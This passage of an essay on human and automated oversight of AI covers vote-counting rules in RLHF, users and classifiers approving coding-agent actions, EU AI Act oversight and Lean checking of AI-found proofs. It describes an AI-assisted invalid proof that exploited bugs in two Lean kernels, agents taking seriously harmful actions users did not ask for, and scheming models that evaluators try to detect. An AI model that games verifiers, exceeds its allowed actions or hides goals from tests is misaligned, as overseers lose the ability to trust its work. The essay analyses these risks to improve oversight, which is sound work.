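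In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such trouble. He considered choices among three or more options and set these conditions:

1. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking.
2. If everyone ranks A above B, so must the group.
3. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two, and not on where they place C.

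The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one person's preferences. The Borda count breaks the third condition. C finishes ahead of B in the example, but if the panel drops A from the ballot, B beats C by 13 to 10 although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result. With only two options, a majority vote meets Arrow's conditions, but someone still has to choose which two.

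Developers who use RLHF also choose a counting rule, perhaps without realising it. Suppose all 23 people compare every pair of options. C wins 25 of these comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20, which are also their Borda scores. A standard reward model trained on these pooled choices gives the highest score to the option with the most wins, so C would score highest. Yet C has the fewest first choices, and a majority prefers B to C.

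Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way around it is to collect scores, which also show how strongly people feel. But adding scores assumes that a 2 means the same thing to everyone. That assumption can be unsafe, as with the psychiatrist who gave almost every reply a 2.

Conitzer and colleagues also discuss rules that select several winners, which would let a chatbot give both 1957 and 1963, for instance, and explain the difference. Chua and colleagues studied how often this might be useful. Twenty Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts, with three people and three replies for each prompt, and could accept as many replies as they liked. For 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two replies. This is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would give about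 80 per cent. The result does show that a developer who keeps only the top reply will often discard others that most people would accept.

Presenting several answers does not help when the chatbot has to choose between actions, such as ending a conversation or continuing it. In such cases the developer can at least announce the rule for counting votes before anyone votes, so that nobody can pick a rule afterwards to get the result they want.

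## Whom laboratories, laws and mathematicians put in the role

Before anyone can count votes, a developer has to choose the voters, and since 2025 several have turned from general crowdworkers to professionals.

### Professionals for hire

In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 generalist annotators. The company told staff it would prioritize specialists and announced it would increase their number tenfold. A month later Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train and test AI models, said it had more than 30,000 people in its pool, earning about $85 an hour on average. Bowman's participants had earned at least $20 an hour in 2022, and Khan's workers $35. OpenAI also turned to specialists for its evaluations, using professionals as graders for GDPval and physicians as reviewers for HealthBench Professional.

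At the pace of Jain's crowdworkers, ten million short judgements would cost $8 million at $20 an hour and $34 million at $85. If each judgement took 15 minutes, the totals would be $50 million and more than $210 million. Developers who pay the higher rate must therefore expect a good deal from experts. This is reasonable for some questions, such as GPQA's science questions, on which skilled non-experts with a search engine did only a little better than guessing.

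This hiring shows what the buyers believe about experts, but not whether experts judge better. A company that replaces its crowdworkers no longer sees how they would have judged the same outputs. If its next model improves, the new annotators are only one of many possible causes. Professionals also write test questions, model answers and marking schemes, so a company might need them even if crowdworkers judged just as well. Companies also copy their rivals, and recruiters have a financial interest in selling more expensive labor.

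### Users who approve an agent's actions

The people who oversee coding agents from day to day are the agents' own users, like the pharmacist, and nobody hired them for the role. Their main tool has been a prompt to allow or refuse the agent's next step.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 per cent of plans for a whole piece of work. The high approval rate need not mean that users are careless, because most single actions are presumably harmless. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

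Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. A *classifier* stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). This classifier is an AI model that blocks actions it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own files and systems.

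The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier let through were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison has gaps. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The article also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Real users could catch dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate and still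 miss more than half.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in which the classifier made the decisions. Users had chosen their own settings, and another AI model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

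Many experienced users had already stopped approving every step. Blockchain News reports that in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

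More interruptions per turn need not mean closer supervision, because a turn covers everything the agent does between two messages from the user. In another study, Anthropic's figures were five actions per turn for novices and twelve for experts. If those figures hold for new and veteran users here, new users interrupt once per hundred actions and veterans about 0.75 times. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the February study, also points out that the default settings required approval for every action, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their taste as they got to know it. Stepping in afterwards also doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

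### What users need to know

The other study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines which users get good results, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that particular task. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notices when it gets one wrong.

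A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved what they set out to do and the record contained firm evidence of it, such as passed tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Working in software made less difference than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

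These figures suggest that the pharmacist's knowledge of drugs would help her more than a programmer's knowledge of code, and that a working knowledge would be nearly as good as mastery. But they don't measure how well she would oversee the model, because a program that passed its tests and pleased its user would count as a success even if it missed a dangerous pair of drugs. The ratings of expertise and success also aren't independent. The model based both on the same transcript, and it rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly could have made its user look more expert.

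### The overseer in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of a medical device. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

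Researchers don't usually test for authority, but an overseer who spots a fault and can't stop the system is no safeguard, however accurate. The Act doesn't specify how accurate an overseer must be, or which competence they need when a task involves several. The pharmacist, for example, has the authority to refuse the installation and is competent in pharmacology, but not in programming. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will resist it. Recchia's freelancers were looking for the AI's mistakes and still became more confident in its wrong answers.

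When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The two-person check requires both people to agree, which reduces false matches but misses more true ones. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm one in a hundred. But faces that look alike to one person tend to look alike to the other, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, both wrongly confirm about one in 27. Confirming matches separately keeps one checker from swaying the other, but it doesn't stop a resemblance from fooling both.

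Most organisations have not had to meet these requirements yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have had to check AI output that no person could have produced or read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge explained this by saying written versions ran to more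 than 250,000 pages.

Lean lets people judge such a proof without following it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called the *kernel* does the checking, and it accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones, regardless of eloquence, reputation or length.

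People still have to establish that the kernel has checked the right thing. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions for doing so. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the announcement.

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
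2. Does the code compile, or run through Lean without errors? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several separately written ones accepted it.

The first question needs a human judge. Mathlib states the hypothesis in two lines of code, which require that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the real part of its input is 1/2. The code excludes the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis does not concern, and the input 1, where the function has no proper value. A reader also has to check the definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the work on that definition more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in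 Lean*, so whoever wrote the proof could not have changed the statement to suit it.

A small slip can change what a formal statement means. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would not accept a proof of this version, but in other cases a misstatement makes the theorem easier to prove. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could have assumed so.

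Some statements are too long to check quickly. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system wrote these definitions and proved the theorem, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because its statement is short and people had already examined the definitions for other reasons.

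Someone also had to check the *axioms*, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, because a dishonest prover could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a check of all 175,187 files on the University of Waterloo's computers. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results behind them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same result at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose model had found the proof. This would be worrying if the verdict were Claude's opinion, but it came from the kernels, and both men published what others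 need to repeat the work.

### A panel of proof checkers

Several kernels checked the proof because one had recently failed. In July 2026, Lean's official kernel accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple number sequence. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Ramana Kumar had produced it with AI help and that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which had a different bug. The official kernel never inspected the invalid step, and the old nanoda accepted it.

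This was judge hacking against a panel of two machines. Their bugs were unrelated, so an ordinary mistake would hardly ever have passed both, but the Collatz proof did. Nobody knows whether the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers fixed the official kernel within an hour of its bug being reported, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

The developers then strengthened the panel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has been mathematically proved never to accept a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision. The software that runs con-leche could still have a bug, so an engineer used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely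 to occur. The developers had asked where the judges' errors might overlap and chose the next judge to make that less likely, which is harder to do with human experts because nobody can yet inspect their blind spots as directly.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof, shortened with Claude's help to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day, and all six kernels accepted it.

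### Certainty before understanding

The kernels showed that the theorem is true, but not why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, which rests on thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove. A number theorist judging the proof by reading it would have been far from a verdict when the machine checks were complete.

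A written proof can be wrong even when its Lean version is valid. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two arguments did not correspond. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace the flawed step until Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The theorem is still proved if it is stated correctly in Lean, but a student who learns the written argument may be learning a mistake.

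People did both jobs for another recent proof. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, quantum computers cannot find the answer with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The proof had a Lean certificate. The company also gave it to four outside theorists, and Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, reorganised it into four main steps and connected each with earlier research. They used Anthropic's public models and took no payment from either company.

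Aaronson (2026), the conjecture's co-author, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because of the certificate and because experts had. He added that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. The kernel had verified the theorem, but judging its significance still required someone who knew the field. When a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the result had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, Aaronson could explain that it rules out one kind of advantage, which he and his co-author had never expected to exist.

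Such people have little time to spare. After OpenAI's release in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has since had to ration its reviewers' attention. It received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. Its committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 50 papers if every paper needed three readers and nobody outside the committee helped.

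According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so the conference now limits each author to five papers. Authors must give their names, agree to public posting of their papers, and submit a video in which one of them explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may prepare the slides with AI, but a human author must present them.

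These rules make the author the first overseer of the AI's work. Someone who can explain for half an hour why a proof works has probably checked it more closely than a hurried reviewer would. But in a talk, a fluent speaker may seem to understand more than a nervous one. The committee describes the rules as experiments, and they don't test correctness directly. Reviewers still have to check the proofs, using whatever help they choose, including AI.

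### Research without a proof checker

Mathematicians could let the kernels check 17 million lines because they had agreed on what the two-line statement meant. For many questions in AI safety, nobody knows how to write an equivalent statement.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable model is safe. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new model is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the research agents are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

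One difficulty is deciding what the evidence measures. Researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. A proof checker could confirm the statistics in a paper on these experiments, and a programmer could confirm that the code runs, but someone must still judge how much a result about a weak model in a laboratory implies about a strong one in use.

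Another difficulty is adding up the evidence. Suppose an overseer begins with even odds on whether the model is scheming and then reads ten papers, each reporting a result twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds in the model's favour become

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

and the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten papers rest on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. The chance of scheming is then

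0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

about fifty times higher. Every paper could be correct in itself and the overall assessment still badly overconfident. This is the problem of shared errors among judges again, but now it affects the evidence as well, and overseers may not know which assumptions the papers share.

AI-written research could make both difficulties worse. Agents built from the same model may repeat one another's errors, and they can produce far more papers than people can read carefully. They may also make mistakes no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being examined. A reviewer looking for the usual human mistakes might never check the file names.

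Experienced researchers can share a mistaken belief. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, despite the lack of evidence for it. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have agreed with one another and been wrong. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake, but AI safety researchers might discover a similar one only after a dangerous model has been released.

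Bowkis and colleagues expect judgements to improve with careful selection and training of judges, better tools for reviewers, and structured discussion such as the *Delphi method*, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. But they think these measures probably won't be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't show how much the better methods would help. They also don't think that debate, or any other way of splitting a question into smaller ones, has solved the problem. Some of the smaller questions will still divide experts, and debate has no good method for combining correlated, uncertain answers.

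They do propose ways to find out more. One is to use research that people finished after the AI agents' training data ended, so that only the experimenters know how it turned out. Another is to have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. Experimenters could use either design to compare specialists, trained generalists and panels on the same AI-written conclusions. The finished research would have to include projects that failed or misled their researchers for a while, since judges who approve everything would score well on a collection of successes.
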